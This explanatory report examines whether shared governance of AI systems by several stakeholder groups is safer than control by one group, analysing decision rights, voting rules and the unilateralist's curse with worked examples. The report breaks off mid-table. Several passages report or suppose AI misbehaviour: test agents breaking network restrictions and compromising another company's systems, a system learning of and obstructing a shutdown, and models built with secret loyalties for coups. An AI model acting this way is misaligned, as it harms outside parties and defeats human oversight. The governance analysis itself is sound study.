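# Does Governing an AI System Through Several Stakeholder Groups Make It Safer Than Control by One Group?

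## What does it mean for several groups to govern one AI system?

The governance of an AI system is the set of arrangements that determine who decides whether to train it, who may use it, how it should behave and when to switch it off. At present, a few people inside the company developing the system make most of these decisions. One alternative, usually called multi-stakeholder governance, divides this power among groups with different interests, such as investors, staff, users, a government and members of the public whom the system could harm. Its supporters give several reasons for dividing the power, including greater safety.

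The release decision is the choice of whether to let people use a system, inside the company or outside it. If a new model passes most of its safety tests but fails one, someone has to decide whether to release it anyway, repair it or shelve it. In October 2026 Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google under oath about a similar case. According to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), she asked them to promise not to launch a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not picked. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe.

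LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that an OpenAI executive told British MPs the company had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough". But Dwyer's promise leaves the judgement with OpenAI, whereas Menin's would have tied the company to a result that it might not control.

### The choices, and the powers over them

Governing an AI system involves more than deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A model can therefore do harm before any customer sees it. Developers also decide whether to start a training run and whether to continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that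 they should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Someone also writes the model's rules of behaviour, orders an emergency stop, and decides when a stopped system may start again. A group that can stop a system but has no say over its restart may only be able to delay its use.

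*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of choices that groups could share. It starts with whether anyone should use AI for a given purpose at all, then covers data, labels, model design, training objectives and the system's behaviour in use. Sharing any of these choices could affect safety. Decisions about training, release and shutdown probably matter most for severe harm, because they determine whether a dangerous system exists and whether anyone can use it.

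A decision right is a defined power over one of these choices. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

- Advise: the holder gives an opinion, which those in charge may ignore.
- Inspect: the holder sees the tests, the records or the model itself. OpenAI's "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations have a right of this kind, although one safety researcher called their access very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
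- Appoint: the holder chooses or removes the people who decide.
- Veto: the holder can prevent an action that others want, such as a release.
- Stop: the holder can halt a training run or a system already in use.

A group may also have the right to propose what the others vote on, or a right to approve, which works as a veto whenever the group withholds approval. The order above is only a rough guide, because the power to appoint most of a board may give a group more influence than a veto over one product.

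A group with the right to stop a model also needs the physical means to do so. When MPs asked what would happen if British intelligence agencies or the state's AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon answered that the company could halt training or deployment of a model it controlled. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, he added that the company does not always control models that other firms host. In this arrangement, the agencies advise the company, which makes the decision but cannot always carry it out alone.

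### Why a consulted group does not share control

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies her ladder to AI and places users in conventional practice on the informing or consultation rungs at best.

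Stakeholder groups can give their opinions on an AI system without getting to decide how it is designed. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) points out that even if a company polls thousands of users and combines their preferences by a careful formula, its own researchers still translate the result into a design. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) distinguishes projects that consult people, who might rank policies, from those that include them in deliberation over ready-made options and those that collaborate with them on candidate designs. Even in collaborative projects, someone else may choose the final design.

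Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a finer scale of how far power has moved from a "unilateral authority" to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly. They define a unilateral authority as an entity that can decide within its field without meaningful checks. At level 0, the authority makes every formal decision. At level 1, the assembly gives advice, which the authority interprets as it wishes. At level 2, the assembly produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it through a predetermined procedure. From level 3, the authority cannot veto a decision that is feasible and within the assembly's remit. Level 4 adds automatic triggers, so the authority cannot avoid a process by never calling one. At level 5, the democratic side also controls the rules of the process.

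In this report, control is shared when at least two groups with different interests hold decision rights over the same system and each can change an outcome against the other's wishes. Level 3 meets this definition for the decisions it covers, but level 1 does not. Level 2 is a borderline case that depends on how easily the authority can use its veto. A developer can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one at level 2 for releases and at level 4 for the document that guides a model's training. Calling a company's governance "shared" therefore makes little sense without naming the decision in question.

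Publishing a model for anyone to download gives outsiders their own copies to use and modify, but it does not share control in this sense either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that it gives the wider public little influence over governance. A single company may decide whether to publish, and afterwards no group, including the developer, can reliably stop people from using the copies.

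### Safety and single-group control

Safety here means a low probability and low severity of serious harm from accidents, misuse, loss of human control, or abuse by whoever controls the system. Dividing power is an obvious remedy for abuse, so a comparison that counted only abuse would favour shared control almost from the start. The advantage is much less obvious for accidents, because several groups can hold the same mistaken belief about a model.

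A body that decides whether to release an AI system can approve an unsafe system (a false approval) or refuse a safe one (a false refusal). A fair assessment of any form of governance has to count both errors, because a body that refused everything would make no false approvals but would deny people useful systems, some of which might prevent harm.

Single-group control means that one group can make the decisive choices about a system without the consent of any other. It takes several forms:

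- A founder with most of the voting shares may be able to push through a release that everyone else opposes.
- A board has such control if its directors answer to nobody outside. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, objected that four directors' decisions could determine OpenAI's course when they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.
- Investors have it if they can replace any director who resists them.
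- A state has it if its officials can order a developer to build or release a system and neither the company nor a court can refuse.

A government may control an AI system alone or share control with other groups. A ministry that commands a developer is the only group in charge. If the ministry can only block releases, and the company still decides what to build and offer, the two share control of release. The number of people making decisions also doesn't determine how many groups are in control. Twelve directors who all answer to the same shareholders may represent one interest, while a board of four could represent two.

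### Several stakeholders, one system

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of research that might help prevent human extinction, contains the most direct treatment of this arrangement in the literature on catastrophic AI risk. It treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a system, and classifies cases by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one stakeholder relies on one system, as would a company with one owner and one model. Single/multi means one stakeholder with several systems, multi/single means several stakeholders with one system, and multi/multi means several of each. A committee of governments that jointly oversees one powerful model would be multi/single, the case this report examines.

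An institution can count as a "single stakeholder" if its members are so well aligned and organised that, from the AI system's perspective, it could pass for a single human. Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets this condition. They also doubt that single/single cases, with one stakeholder and one system, will last. Once a system is powerful, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Other incentives lead people to copy the system, so one system becomes many.

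Critch and Krueger argue that involving several stakeholders can favour public safety. Two groups may each be willing to expose the public to some danger for the sake of their own aims, but a public disaster would hurt both. If both help to govern the system, public safety has two advocates, while each group's private project has only one. But Critch and Krueger caution that more groups can make coordination harder, and that each may leave a well-known danger for another to deal with. Joint governance can also make institutions so dependent on each other that one failure spreads, help them collude against everyone else, or lead to groupthink, where members bend their beliefs towards the group's consensus. They say the question of when joint governance works better than separate governance is beyond the scope of their report.

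They suggest that an emergency shutdown might need the agreement of every stakeholder for some systems, while for others any one stakeholder might have the power to order it. A simple technical form of joint control is a computer that will not run a program until several people have entered their passwords. Nervous stakeholders with the power to order a shutdown could halt the system so often that nobody finds it worth sharing, and a malicious one could use the threat of shutdown as leverage once society depends on the system.

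A committee that governs an AI system faces a problem with no close parallel in an ordinary boardroom. A member who suspects that the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the proposal could fail and the system could learn of it and make a later shutdown harder. The committee therefore needs a way to talk that the system cannot observe or act on.

Sharing control also differs from satisfying everyone. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch says he wants stakeholders to work together in sharing a system, even if that sometimes leaves one of them unhappy. A model could follow a fair average of everybody's values while a single company kept the right to make every decision about it, and several groups could hold vetoes over a model whose behaviour pleases none of them.

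### Two neighbouring questions

How many companies should build advanced AI is a separate question from how many groups should govern one system. Ten rival developers, each controlled by its own founder, are ten cases of single-group control, while a developer with no rivals can still be under shared control. The questions are related because Critch and Krueger think that groups able to share one system would feel less pressure to race each other with their own. The comparison here keeps the number of developers fixed and changes only who controls a given system.

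Legitimacy is different from safety, though writers often argue for both together. A legitimate public vote could approve a dangerous release that an unaccountable engineer would be right to block. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the democratisation of AI governance as spreading influence over decisions so that they reflect the will of the people affected. Ovadya and colleagues list three common defences of democracy: it justifies the use of power, it respects people's moral equality, and it draws on more knowledge than a few rulers have. Only the third is directly about making better decisions.

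*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with government, which is accountable to Parliament. This is primarily a view about who is entitled to decide. Showing that government would decide more safely than a company would require separate evidence.

Legitimacy can still matter as a means to safety. Landemore and Tasioulas suggest that Altman returned within days partly because the board lacked the authority to make his removal last. If they are right, a veto that nobody respects may not protect anyone, even if the company's charter clearly grants it.

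### The missing comparison

A fair test would take many similar AI systems, put some under single-group control and others under shared control, and measure the serious harm from each. Ideally, it would assign the systems at random, because a developer that volunteers to share power may already be more cautious than its rivals. No such study exists for catastrophic AI risk. Critch and Krueger offer an argument, and Bachmann and colleagues state that they present no empirical studies of stakeholder involvement.

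The first obstacle to comparing shared and single-group control is a lack of data. There are only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, and they differ in money, staff, models and customers as well as in governance. Extreme harm is also rare. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of disaster per system were 1% under single-group control and half that under shared control, a study would need about 4,700 system-years under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. That would take too long, and the disasters along the way would be unacceptable.

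Researchers could count smaller failures instead, but the records are poor. The Commons committee found that Britain had no agreed definitions of acceptable harm and no mandatory incident reports. Forecasts cannot yet make up for the poor records. According to ABC Color, Alice Friend of Google told the New York hearing that the science is not rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. False refusals are even harder to count. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had.

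Evidence therefore has to come from other settings. Critch and Krueger recommend studying organisations that have run hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents, including nuclear power plants, air traffic control and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Such cases can show which habits prevent accidents, but they do not isolate the effect of shared control, since a navy, for example, runs its carriers under a single chain of command.

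## Why would sharing control lead to less risk-taking?

People who disagree about what an AI system should do can still agree on outcomes it must avoid. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that nearly everyone would consider many outcomes worse than the present, most obviously one in which humans cannot survive. It builds on that agreement to argue that shared control gives public safety a second advocate. This argument concerns risks that a group takes deliberately, which are easier to analyse than accidental ones because they depend on who gains and who loses. A committee drawn from several institutions should also run fewer accidental risks, because its members can pool what they know.

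### When the people who bear the harm have a vote

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings benefits worth 100 and has a probability p of causing harm worth 1,000. The developer would get 60% of the benefits and suffer 5% of the harm. Users would get 30% of the benefits and suffer 35% of the harm, and the rest of the public would get 10% of the benefits and suffer 60% of the harm. All three groups know p and care only about their own expected gain or loss.

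| Group | Gain from release | Loss if disaster follows | Favours release when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 50 | anything |
| Users | 30 | 350 | below 8.6% |
| Public | 10 | 600 | below 1.7% |
| All three together | 100 | 1,000 | below 10% |

Each limit is the gain divided by the loss. The developer makes a net gain even if disaster is certain, so if it had sole control it would release the model at any p. At a 20% risk, the developer would expect to make 50, while the three groups together would expect to lose 100.

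If each group has one vote and the majority decides, the developer always votes yes and the public almost always votes no, so the users' vote decides. They vote no once the risk reaches 8.6%, close to the 10% at which the release stops being worthwhile overall. Unanimity is too strict in this example, because at a 5% risk the release has a total expected value of 50, but the public would lose 20 and block it. Majority rule does well here only because the users' interests happen to be near the average, and the result would change if the shares were different.

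Outsiders do suffer harms like these. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests broke through network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. *Democratising AI* gives an older example, in which BP saved money through a series of cost-cutting decisions and other people suffered much of the damage from the oil disaster that followed.

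A developer could buy the users' vote. At a 20% risk the users expect to lose 40 and the developer to gain 50, so a payment of 45 leaves both better off. The payment could be a lower price or a free subscription, so it needn't look like a bribe. Together they stand to gain 90 and to lose 400, so they would approve a release at any risk up to 22.5%. At 20% the public would lose 110. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) makes the general point that under any rule short of unanimity, some people can impose costs on others who have not consented.

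When the risk is above 10%, the public would lose more than the other two groups combined would gain, so in principle it could outbid the developer by paying the users to vote no. But millions of people would have to organise the payment, while the developer only has to change its prices. A public representative with a veto would solve that problem, but might demand too much in return for consent. At a 5% risk, for example, the representative might hold out for 50 when the developer could pay the public 25 and still make a good profit.

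The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. In one of their examples, any resident can order repairs to his own street and the whole town pays. He gets all of his benefit but pays only a small part of the cost, so the town spends too much on roads. If more people have to agree, each of them faces fewer unwanted costs, and under unanimity these fall to zero. But bargaining gets harder as the required number rises, and much harder close to unanimity, because every voter can demand the whole benefit in exchange for agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would choose the rule that minimizes the sum of unwanted costs and bargaining costs. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accept that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if bargaining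 were the only cost.

They expect people to demand near-unanimity for collective decisions that could severely harm them. That seems to favour a strong public veto over the most dangerous AI releases. However, their main example is a government changing property rights, and leaving those rights unchanged is usually tolerable. Blocking an AI model that would have prevented deaths also causes severe harm, and the people harmed may not have a vote either.

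The example fits some disasters better than others. If a system could kill everyone, its founder's life would be at risk too, which some people find reassuring. But the founder would still have much more reason than an ordinary citizen to accept the gamble. If all went well, the founder might gain enormous wealth or influence, while the citizen might gain a slightly better assistant.

### Who ends up in sole control

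So far the groups have agreed about the size of the risk. In practice they have to estimate it, and the people who build advanced AI may estimate it as lower than most people would, since someone who thinks the technology is very dangerous may never start a company to develop it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the "winner's curse" at auctions, in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The founder of an AI company could similarly have "won" by being the most hopeful.

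*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each take a step that affects all of them, and each relies on their own judgement, someone takes it more often than is best, even if they are all altruistic. If five people each have a one-in-six chance of wrongly thinking a harmful project worthwhile, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 60%.

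A second group that could veto decisions could correct for a founder's excessive optimism, as long as its members weren't selected for the same optimism. A company's investors and staff may be poor candidates, since many of them chose the company because they shared its founder's hopes. Representatives of the public may be better candidates because they weren't selected this way.

Sharing control reduces risk-taking only if each group can block a decision. Buchanan and Tullock observe that a single road commissioner costs the average taxpayer less than a rule that lets anybody order repairs. By the same reasoning, five groups that could each release a model on their own would probably be more dangerous than one group in sole control.

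There is some doubt about how often the curse does harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their remedy. People who acted without general consent have sometimes been right. But a mistaken release of a very powerful AI system might be impossible to undo, so good average results in the past would offer limited reassurance.

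People in sole control may vary more than others, even if they are no more reckless on average. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested this idea in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, which studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were its only executive on the board, or also held the other top titles. Adjusted for market movements, the spread of average monthly share returns was 1.4% among the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives and 0.7% among the fifth with the least powerful.

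Companies run by their founders stood out most. With differences such as size, age, debt and industry taken into account, their monthly returns strayed further from expectations than other companies' did, by about 18% of the average deviation. They were also more profitable and more highly valued on average. The companies with powerful chief executives included both the best performers and the worst.

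Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. If several people must agree to a project, they will turn down more bad projects than one person would, but also more good ones. The pattern is fairly good evidence that dividing power makes a company's results less extreme. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because share returns are a poor measure of disasters and a company's top executives may all belong to one stakeholder group. Adams and colleagues also mention experiments in which groups seemed to make riskier choices than their members had made alone, but they are unsure whether those results bear on their own.

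Less variation between owners is safer only if an unusually reckless owner would add more risk than an unusually careful one would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical owner runs a 1% risk of disaster, a careful one 0.5% and a reckless one 3%. An even chance of getting the careful or the reckless owner gives an average risk of 1.75%, which is worse than the typical owner's 1%. The reckless owner changes the risk more because a single company can push the technology forward alone but can't make the others pause. But if the typical owner were heading for near-certain disaster, an unusual one might be the only chance of avoiding it.

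In an online debate about this question, one participant claimed that AI developers controlled by one person (Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek) had been worse on safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The participant suggested that sole control may tend to go to people who are especially fond of risk or optimistic about safety. Six companies cannot establish this. They also differ in age, funding, nationality and willingness to publish their models, and any comparison of safety scores would have to account for those differences.

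The claim was a reply to another participant, who had suggested that one person might change course in an emergency, whereas nobody in a large bureaucracy may be able to. Research on ordinary companies gives that suggestion some support. Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that companies were less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times, and that these executives performed better without being paid more. He suggests that they can act faster and are more willing to share information with their boards. A founder who was willing to stop a dangerous model could probably do so quickly, but shared control guards against a founder who is unwilling to stop it.

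### Different groups notice different hazards

Hospital staff who use a model may know that nobody on the night shift has time to check its answers. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign government is trying to steal the model. The developer may know neither, however well it understands the model.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a company cannot replace other people's participation by predicting how they will react to its system. A new technology changes what people do, which in turn changes the conditions it operates in, possibly in ways no designer could foresee. The argument is plausible for harms that develop through use, such as those in a market where many AI systems react to one another. It applies less well to a hidden flaw in a model's training, which outsiders may be no better able to find than the engineers.

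Giving stakeholder groups power gives them a reason to look for hazards and gives the developer a reason to respond to their concerns. Asking for their advice is less burdensome than giving them a veto and may provide the same facts, so the case for sharing power depends on how the developer treats unwelcome news. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A group with the power to delay the tests might have demanded an explanation sooner, though it might equally have accepted the first one it heard.

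Including several groups in a decision does not guarantee that anyone will voice concerns. ARCHES observes that if people privately worry about rare catastrophes but feel uncomfortable raising them, their worries will not affect the collective judgement. Contact with outsiders may reduce groupthink within each institution, or it may lead all the institutions to think alike.

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that nobody may take responsibility for a committee's decisions, so they want a named person to answer for every important one. They would still let others speak. Before a rocket launch, they note, each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A similar rule would let a group that noticed a hazard act before it had persuaded the others. But the people at a launch all want the rocket to fly safely, while groups with rival interests might use a "no-go" for other purposes.

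### Keeping one group from seizing power

Whoever has sole control of a very capable AI system might use it to take over a state, a danger Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in a 2025 study of AI-enabled coups. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

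They describe three routes to such a coup. The leaders of a company or government might make a whole workforce of AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use in the army or the civil service. Or one group might have exclusive access to abilities that would help it take power, such as hacking, weapons design or strategic planning.

Shared control could obstruct all three routes, but through different rights. A group with a say over training could refuse to approve a model that obeys one person above the law. Finding a secret loyalty requires inspectors with enough access and skill to look for it. Access is no longer exclusive if a second group can use the same abilities, and that group has a better chance of detecting and resisting a plot. A vote on public releases would do little against any of these routes, because the plotters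 could use the model internally.

This mechanism works because few groups want another group to rule them. It doesn't require the groups to disagree about risk or have any special insight. This probably makes it the most persuasive argument for shared control, although nobody has yet tested it against an actual AI-enabled coup. It may also reduce accidents. One commenter on the coup study argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily bring in other people to check them, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power.

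Adding a group can also make abuse easier. A government already has an army and a police force, so a share in a powerful AI system might give it the one thing it still needs to abuse its power. Giving more groups direct access also creates more places from which a thief or a disloyal employee could copy the model. Letting groups inspect the system is safer in this respect than giving them copies, but the developer still runs the system, and a veto doesn't protect anyone if the developer can run it in secret.

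### When the added groups want speed

Different values do not make a group cautious. In the invented example, suppose the developer's share belongs equally to its founders and investors. Each would gain 30 from a release and lose at most 25, so both would favour it at any level of risk. If founders, investors and users each have one vote on a board, the founders and investors will form a majority that approves every release, and the board will be no safer than the founders alone.

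Investors with a vote could have strong reasons to oppose a delay, because so much money has been committed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that financial markets have put a price on speed but not on risk. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Users may want cheap access to the newest model. A government may want a military lead, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that democracies' wish to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down.

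Competition can lead even groups that fear a disaster to support a faster release. Suppose a rival will release a system with an 8% chance of the same disaster, but only if this developer holds back. Leaving aside any benefits of the rival's product, the public would now accept a release at any risk below 9.7%, up from 1.7%, because refusing would expose it to the rival's system. If the rival will release its system regardless, the public faces the 8% risk either way, and its limit stays at 1.7%.

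*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race in which the winner takes everything. If a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, its size doesn't affect a developer's decision about whether to lead. But a developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's becomes more eager to lead as the feared harm grows. In such a race, two board members who advocate for public safety might both vote to go faster.

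Much therefore depends on whether releasing a system would keep a rival's system out of use. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. That would be true only if another company's system replaced the one held back. If both systems would otherwise be in use, holding one back still removes a danger. Boards should probably ask for evidence that a rival's system would take its place, since a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to describe its rivals as unstoppable and careless.

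Rivals could feel less pressure to race if they shared control of an AI system. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that must choose between one jointly owned AI system and two separate ones. If they can't agree on what the joint system should do, each may prefer to build its own, which would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. The study therefore recommends early work on systems that several owners could accept. For competing companies, ARCHES warns that sharing control to prevent a race may be hard to reconcile with antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from colluding.

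Rivals can sometimes check each other without owning anything jointly. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspecting an AI developer would be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors would need to learn what a model can do and how the company is using it.

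## How does the voting rule change what gets released or stopped?

The voting rule determines how much weight objections from outside a company carry, and so whether they can prevent a dangerous release. Three groups with the same evidence might release about half of all unsafe AI systems under one rule and fewer than one in a hundred under another. A rule that works well for releases may work badly for emergency stops.

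*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organisations in which two evaluators accept or reject projects but can't always tell good ones from bad. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, so the second evaluator can still accept a project that the first rejected.

Suppose two evaluators each independently approve a project with probability p. A hierarchy, which requires both to approve, accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one to approve, accepts it with probability 2p − p². This is higher whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz were comparing markets with bureaucracies, but the same trade-off arises when several groups decide whether to release an AI system.

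### Three groups and one release

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three groups approves a safe system 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. The groups judge independently, so one group's mistake doesn't make another group more likely to make the same mistake.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for committees of any size. If a release needs at least k approvals from n groups, the probability of release is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for every j from k to n, where p is each group's chance of approving and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j groups out of n. Suppose three groups decide by majority and each has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe system. The chance of exactly two approvals is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%, and the chance of three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the total chance of release is 10.4%.

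| Rule for release | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One group decides | 20% | 80% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Any one may release | 48.8% | 99.2% |

Under majority rule, three groups release fewer unsafe systems and hold back fewer safe ones than a single group does. Requiring unanimity reduces unsafe releases much further, but it also holds back almost half of the safe systems. If any group may release a system alone, the three release more than twice as many unsafe systems as one group in sole control.

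The choice between majority rule and unanimity depends on the stakes. Compared with majority rule, unanimity prevents another 9.6 percentage points of unsafe releases but loses 38.4 points of safe ones, four times as much. Unanimity is therefore better only if the expected harm from releasing everything is more than four times the expected gain. If one system in ten is unsafe, an unsafe release would have to do more than 36 times as much harm as a safe release does good for unanimity to be better.

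By the same arithmetic, a single group should release nothing once expected harm exceeds four times expected gain. Three groups that must all agree can still do better than a total ban until the ratio reaches 64, so at high stakes, shared control may allow useful releases that no single group of equal skill could justify. Above 64, even three approvals are too little evidence for a release. A risk of human extinction would probably put the ratio well above 64, and the groups would need far more accurate tests before a release was worthwhile under any voting rule.

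Adding groups can help if the voting rule is adjusted to the larger number. Five groups that need four approvals would approve 0.7% of unsafe systems and 73.7% of safe ones, which is better on both counts than requiring unanimity among three. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than one for each new member. However, each extra evaluation costs money, and they write that organisations could easily reach perfect decisions without that cost.

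### Groups that make the same mistake

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the groups judge independently. Suppose that half the time the three groups form one shared judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the developer's test report, and that otherwise they judge independently. Under a unanimity rule, they would then approve 10.4% of unsafe systems (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%), thirteen times as many as with full independence. Under majority rule, they would approve 15.2%, not much better than the single group's 20%.

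Adding more groups of the same kind would barely help. A unanimity rule would still let through at least 10% of unsafe systems, however many groups joined, because the shared judgement alone accounts for that many. Two fully independent groups that both had to agree would approve only 4%. A group that runs its own tests may therefore add more protection than several groups that read the developer's test results.

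The same weakness affects the best-known mathematical argument for majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces it to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. His theorem applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters judge independently and that they all have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

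Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' competence and their independence are in fundamental tension. For example, if the members of an AI board all read the same expert analysis, each of them will probably judge better, but they may all repeat any error it contains.

Majority voting can also be less safe than control by one group when each group is more likely to miss a flaw than catch it. Suppose tests often fail to reveal a certain kind of flaw, so each group misses it 60% of the time. A majority of three independent groups would miss it 64.8% of the time. Requiring unanimous approval for release would still help, since all three would miss the flaw only 21.6% of the time.

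### Groups that want different things

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members have the same aims and differ only in judgement, but stakeholder groups also differ in what they want. Suppose one of the three groups has so much money at stake that it votes for every release. Under majority rule, a release then needs a vote from only one of the other two groups, so 36% of unsafe systems get through instead of 10.4%. Under unanimity the figure rises only to 4%, because both of the other groups still have to agree.

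A group that opposes every release has the reverse effect. Under unanimity, nothing gets released, while under majority rule the other two groups must both approve a release, which would let through 4% of unsafe systems and 64% of safe ones. Unanimity protects against a reckless member and majority rule against an obstructive one, so the choice depends on which kind of member a board is more likely to have. A board that includes investors probably has more reason to worry about recklessness.

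*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested voting among parties that shared one AI model and could propose changes to it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, two parties passed a change that did not affect them but harmed the third. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn and the model swung back and forth. Under unanimity, one mistaken party could block a correct repair. A party that misreported its own needs could also get a false value approved, even though everyone had a veto, as long as that value still left everyone better off than no change.

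The tests also included a rule under which a veto stood only if an independent laboratory re-measured the disputed cases. The rule resolved the conflicts, but the tests used the true answers as the laboratory's measurements, so it was bound to succeed. A real laboratory could be wrong about an AI system or depend on the developer for access to it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The "any one may release" rule can arise without anyone choosing it. If three co-owners each hold a full copy of a model, any of them can publish it, whatever their agreement says. The 48.8% in the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for harmful projects to go ahead when several well-meaning people can each act alone.

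Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with Australia's wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but only one needed to think it was a good idea. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants became the country's most hated pests.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes the curse as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to approach the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it. When any member can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the action's value.

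People who know they are in this position can correct for it by acting only when a project looks good by some margin. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best margin when two people can act is about half the typical error in one person's estimate. When four can act, it is about the full typical error. A majority vote is simpler, and in a five-person example it did almost as well as decision makers who knew the project's true value.

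Bostrom and colleagues are unsure who should vote. A vote among only those able to carry out a project may favour action because they, like the founder of an AI company, may be unusually optimistic. Including members of the public could correct this, but most of them would know much less about the system.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" responds to the objection that people who acted alone have often done good. It argues that successes may be easier to remember than failures. It adds that strong pressure to conform may have restrained people in the past, in which case the curse, which leads to too much independent action, would have moved them closer to the right amount. That defence is plausible for science before the Enlightenment, when the Church discouraged independent thought. It is harder to apply to AI companies, which earn money and prestige by being first.

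The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project, because the lowest estimate then determines the outcome and too many good projects are stopped. This is why requiring unanimity to release a system blocks 48.8% of the safe systems in the table.

### Stopping a system that is already running

Suppose the same three groups review a system in use, and each votes to stop an unsafe system 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time.

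| Rule for stopping | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 0.8% |
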